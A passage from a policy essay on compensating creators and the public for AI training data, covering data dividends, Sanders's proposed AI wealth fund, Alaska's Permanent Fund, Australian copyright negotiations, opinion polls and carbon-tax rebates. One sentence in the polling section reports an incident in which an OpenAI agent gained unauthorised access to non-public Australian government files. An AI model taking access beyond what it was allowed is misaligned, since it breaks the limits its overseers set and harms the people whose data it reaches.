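The weak point is the process of claiming damages. Gans assumes that everyone can see each creator's loss once the AI is on sale, and acknowledges that a real system would have to account for the cost of calculating damages. Brinsa (2026), a commentator responding to a more recent essay by Gans, objects in *Involuntary Credit* that creators would have to pay to prove their losses. A novelist whose income has fallen would have to pay an expert to show that AI caused the fall before receiving any compensation. According to Brinsa, Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed".

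The sums support the objection. In the 2018 survey of British writers, median writing income was £3,000 a year. If AI halved that, the typical writer would lose £1,500 a year, barely enough to pay an expert for a day. With several AI products on the market, she would also have to show which one caused the loss. Collective claims could spread these costs, but a body that gathered evidence and divided the proceeds would start to resemble a collecting society.

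Gans would also end fixed damages for training copies. Fixed damages largely explain why the Anthropic settlement paid about $3,000 a book. Big publishers with detailed sales records could probably still make a claim, so the liability rule would suit them better than the writers who most need help. A statutory licence would pay those writers without requiring them to prove a loss, but the payments would be small.

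Brinsa also points out that one half of the plan could take effect without the other. A court can decide that training is fair use, but compensation would need an act of Congress. Gans has filed a brief in the New York case against OpenAI, and in October 2026 the company cited it among the filings that support fair use. If OpenAI wins and Congress does nothing, developers would get the free training that Gans proposes, and creators would have no new right to compensation.

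## Would a data dividend to everyone avoid these problems?

A data dividend would pay every member of the public, whether or not they had ever published anything. Paying everyone the same amount would avoid the most expensive jobs in the older schemes, which are finding owners, matching them to works and deciding what each work is worth. But the payment would not compensate creators in particular, and it would be small. A 5% charge on $50 billion of AI sales would give each American about $7 a year.

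### From wages for data to shares in AI companies

The idea grew out of a proposal to pay people for data as if it were work. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) argued that technology companies treat users' data as free, which gives users little reason to supply good data and divides the gains unequally. One co-author, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, had suggested in a 2013 book that people be paid for their data. Another, the economist Glen Weyl, developed the idea with the legal scholar Eric Posner in *Radical Markets* (2018).

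Their explanation is market power. When a few companies buy nearly all of something, they can hold its price down by buying less, much as a town's only employer can hold down wages. Brookings' *Should we treat data as labor?*, a summary by the same group, suggests more competition, a possible "minimum data wage", and data unions that could organise strikes and vouch for the quality of members' data.

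Unions have helped some workers who already belonged to one. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, report that journalists at *Le Monde* used their union to win 25% of the newspaper's AI revenue. But only seven of the 24 major data deals in their study paid the people who made the material. Reddit's users, who have no union and no contract to negotiate, got nothing.

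A data wage would also need a record of who supplied what, so it would run into the same problems as a training fund. A dividend does not need that record, and politicians have found it easier to promise. In his first State of the State address, in February 2019, California's governor Gavin Newsom said he had asked his team to develop a "Data Dividend" and told Californians that "your data has value and it belongs to you". According to KQED's *Gov. Gavin Newsom Wants Users to Profit From Online Data*, he gave no hint of whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else.

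California's data dividend proposal came to nothing, according to a 2024 Los Angeles Times opinion column, *Newsom and lawmakers bow to Google, sticking it to the news industry*. That year, state legislators tried to make platforms pay for news. One bill would have raised about $1 billion a year from Google, Amazon and Meta, mostly for reporters' salaries and schools. Newsom regarded it as a tax, and the state settled for a deal worth nearly $250 million over five years, of which Google would pay about $173 million.

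By 2026 the proposals had moved from paying for data to public ownership of part of the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, outlined a public wealth fund in April and had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials. Newsom now wants a national fund to take a large stake in the AI economy and use the revenue to support workers displaced by automation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Gavin Newsom Proposes AI Equity Fund with Only a Few Details* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Tom Steyer, a billionaire who ran to succeed Newsom, proposed taxing AI companies to pay for education, job training and possibly cash dividends.

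Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most specific plan on 18 June 2026. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales would hand over half their stock in a one-time tax, Fortune (2026) reported. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the $7 trillion fund each year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That 5% is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people.

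The payments are less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Fast-growing companies rarely pay out 5% of their value each year, so the fund would probably have to sell shares, which would shrink its stake. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the loss, not the government. The government would owe nothing, but the public would own half the shares through the fund and so bear half the loss.

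These funds are not strictly data dividends, because they pay a return on shares. But Sanders justifies his fund by the source of the training data, arguing in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should benefit. Taken literally, that would mean paying people in every country, and $350 billion shared among eight billion people is about $44 each.

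### What happens when the payments aren't equal

A dividend doesn't have to be equal, and many supporters have assumed that people whose data helped an AI system more should receive more. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, using ten datasets for simple tasks such as recognising spam or telling whether a product review was positive. They estimated how much worse each model would do without a particular item of data, then used those estimates to divide a pool of money.

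The conversion turned out to matter a great deal, partly because some data makes a model worse and nobody wants to send the contributor a bill. Suppose most people's data scores between −1 and 1, and one person's very misleading entry scores −100. There are two simple ways to get rid of the negative numbers:

- Add 100 to every score. Almost everyone now has between 99 and 101, so the payments are nearly equal.
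- Count every negative score as zero. Someone with a score of 1 is paid, and someone with −1 gets nothing.

The simulated payments were almost equal with the first method. With the second method, and with another that ignored the minus signs, some sets of payments had a Gini coefficient of about 0.80, twice that of American incomes. In one dataset, ignoring the minus signs also made the median payment to men 2.5 times the median payment to women.

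Prolific contributors caused a separate problem in the Amazon and Yelp reviews, where a fixed sum per review gave most of the money to a small number of people. Adding up each person's scores before converting them to money made payments nearly equal again, because helpful and unhelpful reviews partly cancelled out.

The simulations were small, and the paper is a working draft that predates modern chatbots. But its estimates were already much less reliable for neural networks, the kind of model behind those chatbots. The correlation between an item's estimated and actual effect was 0.93 for the simplest type of model and 0.24 for a neural network. A government would also need access to each company's data and models to estimate these effects. The fairest-looking results were close to an equal payment anyway, so the measurement would seem to add little.

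### What an equal payment gives up

An equal payment would not depend on whose work was used. A novelist with 20 books in the training data would get the same as a neighbour who had never written anything, and somebody abroad whose blog was used to train the model would get nothing. Under a training fund, foreign writers would at least have a claim, even if many never received the money.

A dividend also would not encourage anyone to create more. In Peukert's model, payments are worthwhile only because they lead to new works, but a writer would receive the same dividend whether she finished her next book or abandoned it. By that standard, the dividend would have costs but no benefit. Its supporters, though, mostly want to spread the gains from AI.

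People who lose their work to AI would receive no more than anyone else. An illustrator whose income had fallen by $20,000 would get the same $7 as a retired dentist. Newsom's 2026 fund is better designed for her, but somebody would have to decide which workers AI had displaced, which is difficult. Unless legislators said otherwise, a dividend also wouldn't settle copyright claims, so developers might have to pay both the public and the rightsholders who sued them.

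### Alaska's dividend

Sanders's office cites the precedent of Alaska, the best-known example of a government paying an equal dividend to nearly everyone. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state can invest the principal but not spend it. The fund now holds more than $80 billion in shares, bonds and property, and the annual dividend comes from its investment earnings, not directly from that year's oil revenue.

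Alaska's original dividend law would have paid residents $50 for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959, so the longest-standing residents would have received $1,050 and new arrivals $50. The state defended this partly as recognition of residents' past contributions. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), and the state made equal payments of $1,000 that year instead.

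To receive the dividend now, a person must:

1. have lived in Alaska for the whole of the previous calendar year and intend to stay;
2. meet rules on absences and some criminal convictions;
3. apply between January and March, every year, with parents applying for their children.

More than 600,000 of Alaska's about 740,000 residents receive the state's Permanent Fund dividend. The office that runs it costs roughly $10 million a year, or about $15 a recipient. That is around 1.5% of a $1,000 dividend, far below the 10% that established European collecting societies keep on average.

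A dividend also leads to different mistakes, because officials have to decide who is a resident instead of whose oil it was. In 2021 Alaska settled a lawsuit over its treatment of same-sex military couples. The state had continued to deny dividends to some spouses stationed elsewhere for years after a court struck down its ban on same-sex marriage. Anyone who misses the deadline also loses that year's payment.

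Alaska's dividend is so popular that it shapes the whole state budget. The state abolished its income tax in 1980, when oil money was plentiful. In 1999, with oil income falling, the government asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, and about 83% said no. After oil prices collapsed again, Governor Bill Walker halved the 2016 dividend to $1,022. The state supreme court upheld the cut the next year, ruling that legislators decide the dividend through the ordinary budget.

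Since 2018 Alaska has drawn about 5% of its Permanent Fund's average value each year to pay for both government and dividends, so a larger dividend leaves less for schools and roads. Mike Dunleavy was elected governor that year after promising a full dividend. In his first budget he proposed a payment of about $3,000 along with deep cuts, including to the state university, and opponents began a campaign to recall him. The 2019 dividend was $1,606. It rose to $3,284 in 2022, including an extra payment for energy costs, and fell to $1,000 in 2025.

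Alaskans' attachment to the dividend has probably helped protect the fund from politicians who wanted to spend it, but since 2016 legislators have set the size of the payment without following the old formula.

### Oil has an owner

Alaska can charge oil companies royalties because the state owns most of the land its oil comes from, and companies need a lease to drill there. Nobody owns training data in that way. Authors and publishers own the copyright in books, websites control access to their pages, and in most countries people have some rights over their personal data without owning it as property. A government that took money from AI companies on the public's behalf would therefore be taxing them.

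Data also differs from oil because it can be reused. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that many companies can use the same data at once, and that its value depends on what else the buyer already has. A government could not withhold the contents of the web from a developer in another country that already had a copy, the way Alaska can refuse to let a company drill.

Sanders's office argues that "when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." The claim that collective knowledge is a public resource, like an oilfield, is a reasonable moral argument, but it doesn't create a property right. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that no legal mechanism existed for giving Americans equity in AI companies. Sanders would create one with the stock tax, which the companies would almost certainly challenge in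 court. A levy on sales would be legally simpler but would raise much less.

### How much each person would get

The sum per person is the levy divided by the population:

payment per person = AI revenue × levy rate ÷ population

The table applies a 5% levy to three assumed levels of annual revenue and divides the money among 340 million Americans. The first level, $50 billion, is the revenue of the developer in the earlier example. The last two columns show how much of the money would be spent on distributing it, at $1 a person with an automated system and at $15 a person, as in Alaska.

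| AI revenue | Money raised | Payment per person, before costs | Cost at $1 a person | Cost at $15 a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $7.35 | 14% | 204% |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | $29.41 | 3% | 51% |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | $147.06 | 0.7% | 10% |

A system like Alaska's, in which each person applies every year, would cost twice what the smallest levy raised. Alaska's running costs are low relative to the money it pays out only because the dividend is large.

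Paying a dividend automatically is realistic where the tax authority already has people's bank details. In 2020 Congress gave federal agencies about $410 million to send out the first round of pandemic payments. They made about 160 million payments, many covering a whole household, so sending each one cost around $2.50. The tax authority still had to write to about nine million people who might have been eligible but didn't normally file a tax return. People with no bank account or fixed address would be the hardest to reach with a dividend, just as people outside the music business are the hardest for the MLC to pay.

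Costs aside, each payment is small because the money is split among so many people. The $2.5 billion that gives each American $7 would have come to about $5,100 for each book claimed in the Anthropic settlement. In India, which has more than four times as many people, it would come to less than $2 a person. For a 5% levy to pay every American $1,000, AI companies would need sales of $6.8 trillion a year, about a fifth of the output of the American economy.

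Saving the money first, as Alaska did, would make the early payments even smaller. If the government put $10 billion a year into a fund for ten years and then paid out 5% of it annually, each person would get about $15 a year, ignoring investment growth.

A payment of $29 would cover about a month of an AI subscription, so it may make more sense to spend the money collectively. Ten billion dollars a year would make a noticeable difference to a school or library budget. Vincent and colleagues note that paying for schools or infrastructure also removes the need to value anyone's data. Texas and New Mexico have long used their state funds mainly for education, according to Fortune.

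## Does compensation make people more willing to support AI development?

Compensation makes many creators more willing to license their work for AI training, provided they can still refuse. No published poll or experiment appears to have compared public support for AI with and without a payment scheme, so nobody knows whether compensation would make the wider public more supportive. The nearest tested example is the carbon tax, which Canada and Switzerland paired with payments to residents. Many residents didn't know about the payments or underestimated them, and Canada scrapped its consumer charge in 2025.

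Creators decide whether to license something they own, while most voters own nothing that a developer would pay for and can only judge whether the arrangement is fair. Creators are also a small group. In Australia, 4.2% of workers have cultural and creative jobs, according to EconoTimes' *Some Grayndler Artists Question Australia's AI Copyright Options* (2026), though the figure is 10% in the prime minister's constituency.

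### What British creators asked for

In 2024 ALCS, the British authors' society, surveyed its members about the use of their work to train AI. The Express Tribune's *With a collective licence, UK authors get a slice* (2025) reported that 81% of writers supported a collective licence if it ensured compensation and transparency. The article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the question. ALCS also had an interest in the result, because it was developing such a licence with the Copyright Licensing Agency.

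The 81% figure measures support for a licence, not for AI. A novelist who thinks the technology is harmful may still want payment if developers are going to use her books anyway. The high claim rate in the Anthropic settlement is just as ambiguous, because accepting $3,000 from a company that pirated a book is not much evidence of goodwill towards it.

The British government had instead proposed an exception that would let developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. It asked the public to choose between this and other options, and about 11,500 people and organisations replied. According to Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, 7% wanted no change to the law and 3% wanted the exception with an opt-out.

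People with the most at stake are the most likely to answer a consultation, so the responses don't measure public opinion. They also don't show whether respondents cared more about payment or permission, since a licence normally involves both. But they did show ministers that almost no respondents wanted the government's plan. In March 2026 the government dropped it without choosing a replacement, according to *Key takeaways from the UK Government’s 18 March 2026 report* (2026), a summary by the picture-industry association CEPIC. The government did recognise that independent creators needed simpler ways to license their work.

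The British exception offered creators no money. Australia's government considered a similar default with payments attached, and creators' organisations opposed that too.

### Australia's creators' fund

Australian law has no general exception for data mining, so a company that wants to train AI there on copyrighted work needs permission. In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out creating such an exception. Her department repeated that position to its advisory group on copyright and AI, while continuing to examine licensing arrangements.

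*AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reported that by mid-2026 AI companies were offering to pay into a fund for creators every year, much like a subscription, and to invest tens of billions in data centres. In return, Australia would let them mine text and data without permission. Anthropic, which was looking for a second base for training its models, declined to comment on the negotiations.

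The Copyright Agency, which collects payments for Australian authors, publishers and visual artists, rejected the offer. Its chief executive, Josephine Johnston, said the fund would leave creators' rights at "the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse". Michael Miller, the executive chairman of News Corp Australasia, wanted the companies to negotiate directly with the material's owners. News Corp already had a deal with OpenAI, so it needed a fund less than most rights holders did.

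Eighteen media organisations had already issued a joint statement in May against relaxing the law. On 2 July, creators led by the music society APRA AMCOS took their case to Parliament House with an open letter signed by more than 7,000 people, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations* (2026). Two weeks later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that no company would use Australian work to train AI without the artist's control, according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). He said artists should also control the price, and that anything less was theft.

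In September, independent senator David Pocock tabled confidential consultation slides titled *AI on Australian Terms*. *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (Information Age, 2026) described two options, and EconoTimes added details of the payments. The table compares the two options with the fund.

| Proposal | What the developer does | What it may then train on | How a creator refuses | Who is paid |
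|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' fund | Pays in every year | Works in general, under a new exemption | Not specified in the reported offer | Creators, through the fund |
| Licensing quota | Signs deals with enough rightsholders | Any Australian work without digital protection | By digitally protecting the work | Only the rightsholders with deals |
| Collective scheme | Signs deals with rightsholders' bodies | Works across the sector, including non-members' | By digitally protecting the work | Members and non-members, through a central administrator or an extended collective licence |

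The slides don't specify the size of the quota or how long the deals would last. If record labels and newspapers filled the quota, an illustrator with no deal would receive nothing, and developers could still train on her pictures unless she had protected them. For her, that option would be little better than the unpaid exception Britain had just abandoned.

The opposition's legal spokeswoman, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until it could get past the barrier of existing copyright law. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, replied that the industry would license its music: "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." At the end of September, Rowland said the government preferred voluntary licensing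 and wasn't pursuing a broad exception.

The campaign continued after the consultation closed. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, warned that the proposals could turn the country into a copyright "tax haven", according to The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026). Sims helped write the Australian code that got Google and Facebook to pay news publishers. The Point's *'Disbelief and anger'* (2026) reported that more than 400 cartoonists and comic artists signed another letter within four days in early December.

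Payment had more support in Parliament. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that both houses set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August. The committee published its final report on 24 November. In Recommendation 31, it asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators and rightsholders to get paid by companies training language models in Australia, with strong penalties for companies that don't comply. *AI is learning from creators' work* (Karnika Bansal, 2026) notes that the committee didn't say how the payments would work, and that it wanted both stronger copyright and continued AI investment. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027.

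Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) presented this as the governing party winning over the opposition, with the music industry still against any change. That is the best evidence in the Australian dispute that compensation can widen political support, but it is limited because committee members could agree on the principle of payment without agreeing on who may refuse. APRA AMCOS's response, *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), praised the finding that creators must keep control of their work.

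### Why turn down the money?

Many of the organisations that rejected these schemes exist to collect money for creators. Their main objection is to losing the right to refuse.

The right to refuse is valuable even to people who would never use it. The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creators and companies across the creative industries, told Albanese that rightsholders can negotiate a fair price because they can turn down a bad one. Under a statutory licence, an owner who thinks the fee is too low cannot withhold the work. The coalition expected creators to receive a tiny fraction of what their work was worth under such a licence.

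A fixed fee could undercut deals the music industry has already made with AI companies. The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) told the committee about eighteen of these deals and has counted nine more since. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups similarly warned in an October letter to Albanese that a pool of money would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences.

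Creators also doubted that the money would last. *Australia's creators are not a tech subsidy*, an open letter published by the record labels' association, ARIA, objected to payment through "a fund a tech company can shut down when it stops being useful". This is a fair criticism of a voluntary fund but a weaker one of a statutory licence, which only legislators could end.

The Digital Creators Coalition also argued that a fund reserved for Australians would break Australia's trade agreement with the United States, which requires Australia to treat American rightsholders no worse than its own. Opening the fund to foreigners would solve that problem, but much of the money would then leave the country, which would make the fund harder to defend to Australian voters.

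These organisations don't necessarily speak for every creator. A label that can point to 27 successful deals has a lot to lose from a fixed price, whereas a freelance photographer whom no AI company will ever approach has very little. Some of the writers ALCS surveyed probably wanted a collective licence because they couldn't negotiate alone. But the licence ALCS was preparing was voluntary, so their support for it doesn't show that they would support a scheme they couldn't leave.

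AI companies haven't consistently wanted statutory licences either. The AIIA (2025), the Australian technology industry's trade body, opposed both statutory and extended collective licences because it feared they would disrupt licensing markets and put off investors. ARIA (2025) welcomed a finding by the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, that there was no case for intervening in those markets. The technology and recording industries both preferred to bargain, though they disagreed about what should happen when bargaining failed. In India, both sides also opposed a planned compulsory licence.

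### What worries voters

American voters' best-documented worries about AI are much broader than copyright. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reported that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. According to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

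Neither figure measures how much of this unease comes from unpaid training. Some people who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about artists. But paying authors wouldn't slow development unless the charge were large, and it wouldn't make a dangerous system safer. It therefore gives people who mainly worry about human survival little reason to change their minds.

People do care about training when pollsters ask about it directly. RedBridge Group surveyed 1,524 Australians online for the recording industry in October 2026, a few weeks after the consultation slides became public. ARIA's *Four in five Australians say don't change copyright laws for big tech* reported these results:

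- 78% would keep the rule that AI companies need permission to use Australian creative work, even if some companies then chose not to train there. 9% would change it.
- 74% said creators should have the right to decide whether developers train on their work, and 12% said they should not.
- 33% supported AI companies training models in Australia.
- 52% said they would be more likely to support a party that kept the permission rule, and 14% less likely.

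The third of people who supported training in Australia were, if anything, keener on creators' control than the public as a whole, with 82% saying creators should decide. So people who dislike AI aren't the only ones who want creators' permission to be required. But supporters were slightly less likely than the public to want to keep the current law, at 71%.

ARIA has an obvious interest in these results. It didn't report a question about the compromise under discussion, which would pay creators but require them to opt out to stop the use of their work. Someone who wants to keep the permission rule might accept that compromise or reject it just as firmly. The voting question is also weak evidence of how people would vote, because elections involve more than one issue.

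In February 2026 CCIA, a technology industry trade body, published *British Voters Back AI-Friendly Copyright Reform to Allow Research and Training* (2026), based on research by Freshwater Strategy. It reported that 68% of British voters use AI assistants and that 72% of those users, or about half of all voters, have benefited personally. The two polls covered different countries and asked different questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But each result suited the organisation that commissioned the poll, which suggests that many people have no settled view on copyright and respond to how the pollster describes the choice.

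The RedBridge poll also asked about an incident in which an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to non-public Australian government files. After the incident, 68% of respondents said they trusted AI companies less, and a training fund can't restore trust lost in this way.

### A poll that would answer the question

An inexpensive experiment could test the effect of compensation. Researchers would describe the same plan for AI development to three randomly chosen groups. The first would hear nothing about payment, the second that creators will be paid but can't refuse, and the third that creators will be paid and can refuse. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they support the plan. Comparing support in the first two groups would show the effect of payment, and comparing the last two would show the effect of letting creators refuse.

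The sample has to be fairly large. For the usual standards of statistical evidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the plan in the two groups. If payment raised support from 33% to 38%, researchers would need about 1,430 people per group, or 4,300 in all. A poll the size of RedBridge's, split into only two groups, could reliably detect a difference of about seven points but would often miss one of five.

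Even a good experiment would measure people's reaction to a description they had just read. For a real fund to have a similar effect, most voters would have to hear about it, believe that it was paying people and remember it, and as carbon taxes show, this can be difficult.

### Carbon-tax rebates

A carbon tax raises the price of fuels that cause climate change. Some governments return the money as equal payments, hoping to make the tax popular, because people who use less fuel than average get back more than they pay. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works by surveying the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of a national carbon charge with rebates in 2019. They also ran a large survey in Switzerland, which had returned carbon revenue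 to residents for years.

In Canada and Switzerland, few people knew about the carbon tax rebates, and those who did tended to underestimate them. Mildenberger and colleagues told some respondents the true amount for someone in their position. Support for the tax rose modestly in Switzerland, but the information may have reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters. Opinions of the rebate followed party loyalty more closely than people's own gains.

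People overlooked the money partly because of how governments paid it. In Switzerland it came as a deduction on health insurance bills. Canadians first received it as a credit on their annual tax return, but paid the charge every time they bought petrol. From 2022 Canada sent separate payments four times a year, but some banks labelled them so vaguely that recipients couldn't tell what they were for. In 2024 the government renamed the payment the Canada Carbon Rebate to make its purpose clearer.

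By then the opposition Conservatives were campaigning to "axe the tax". The parliamentary budget office had found that most households received more from the rebate than they paid in direct costs, and a family of four in Ontario was due C$1,120 in 2024–25. On his first day as prime minister, in March 2025, Mark Carney nevertheless cut the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The last regular rebate went out that month.

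A data dividend would face many of the same problems, and the payments would be much smaller. In the earlier example, a 5% levy on $200 billion of AI revenue would pay a family of four about $118 a year, roughly a seventh of the Ontario rebate. Alaskans are unlikely to overlook their dividend, because it is much larger and they have to apply for it.

The comparison with a fund for creators is looser, because Canadian drivers paid the carbon charge themselves and got a rebate meant to make up for it, whereas AI companies would pay into the fund. The companies might raise their prices, but customers would be unlikely to notice a separate charge, so a fund would probably provoke less opposition than a carbon tax.

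It would also pay fewer people, so most voters would never receive a payment and would know even less about it than Canadians knew about their rebates. Voters may still care about fairness to others, as the Australian poll suggests, and one well-publicised payment to a popular author might persuade them more than thousands of small ones. The Canadian evidence is little help on this question, because it concerns money people received themselves. It does suggest that telling opponents about a payment may not win them over once a policy has become a matter of party loyalty.

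### Could a failing fund cost more support than none?

A fund that promised to pay creators and then didn't might leave AI companies less popular than if nobody had promised anything. No study has tested this, but the older schemes give some idea of when it is likely.

Many schemes have failed without angering the public. The British government recommended keeping its orphan-works licence even though no rightsholder had received anything, and most French phone buyers don't know they pay a levy. Voters who have never heard of a training fund won't blame anyone for how little it pays out.

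Creators are more likely to notice problems with payment, as authors did when publishers wrongly claimed part of their Anthropic payments. The 81% of British writers who supported a licence did so on condition that they were compensated. If such a licence paid only half of its supporters, about 40% of all the writers surveyed would not receive the compensation they were promised.

Slow payment would make this worse, because under a compulsory licence creators would lose the right to refuse on the first day, while the payments could take years. In the United States, the MLC will take about six years to start sharing out its first unmatched royalties. An illustrator who waited that long would have lost her bargaining power well before she could tell whether the fund worked. Without a fund, she would keep whatever rights the law already gave her, including the right to join a class action like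 the one the Australian firm Shine Lawyers began investigating in November 2026.

That risk is much smaller where creators can leave. A writer who joins a voluntary licence and never gets paid can withdraw, having lost little except time. Legislators could give people under a compulsory scheme similar protection by making the licence lapse if the fund failed to pay out a set share of the money by a set date. Developers would dislike the uncertainty and might have to stop selling models they had already trained, but they would have a strong reason to help the fund find the people it owed.
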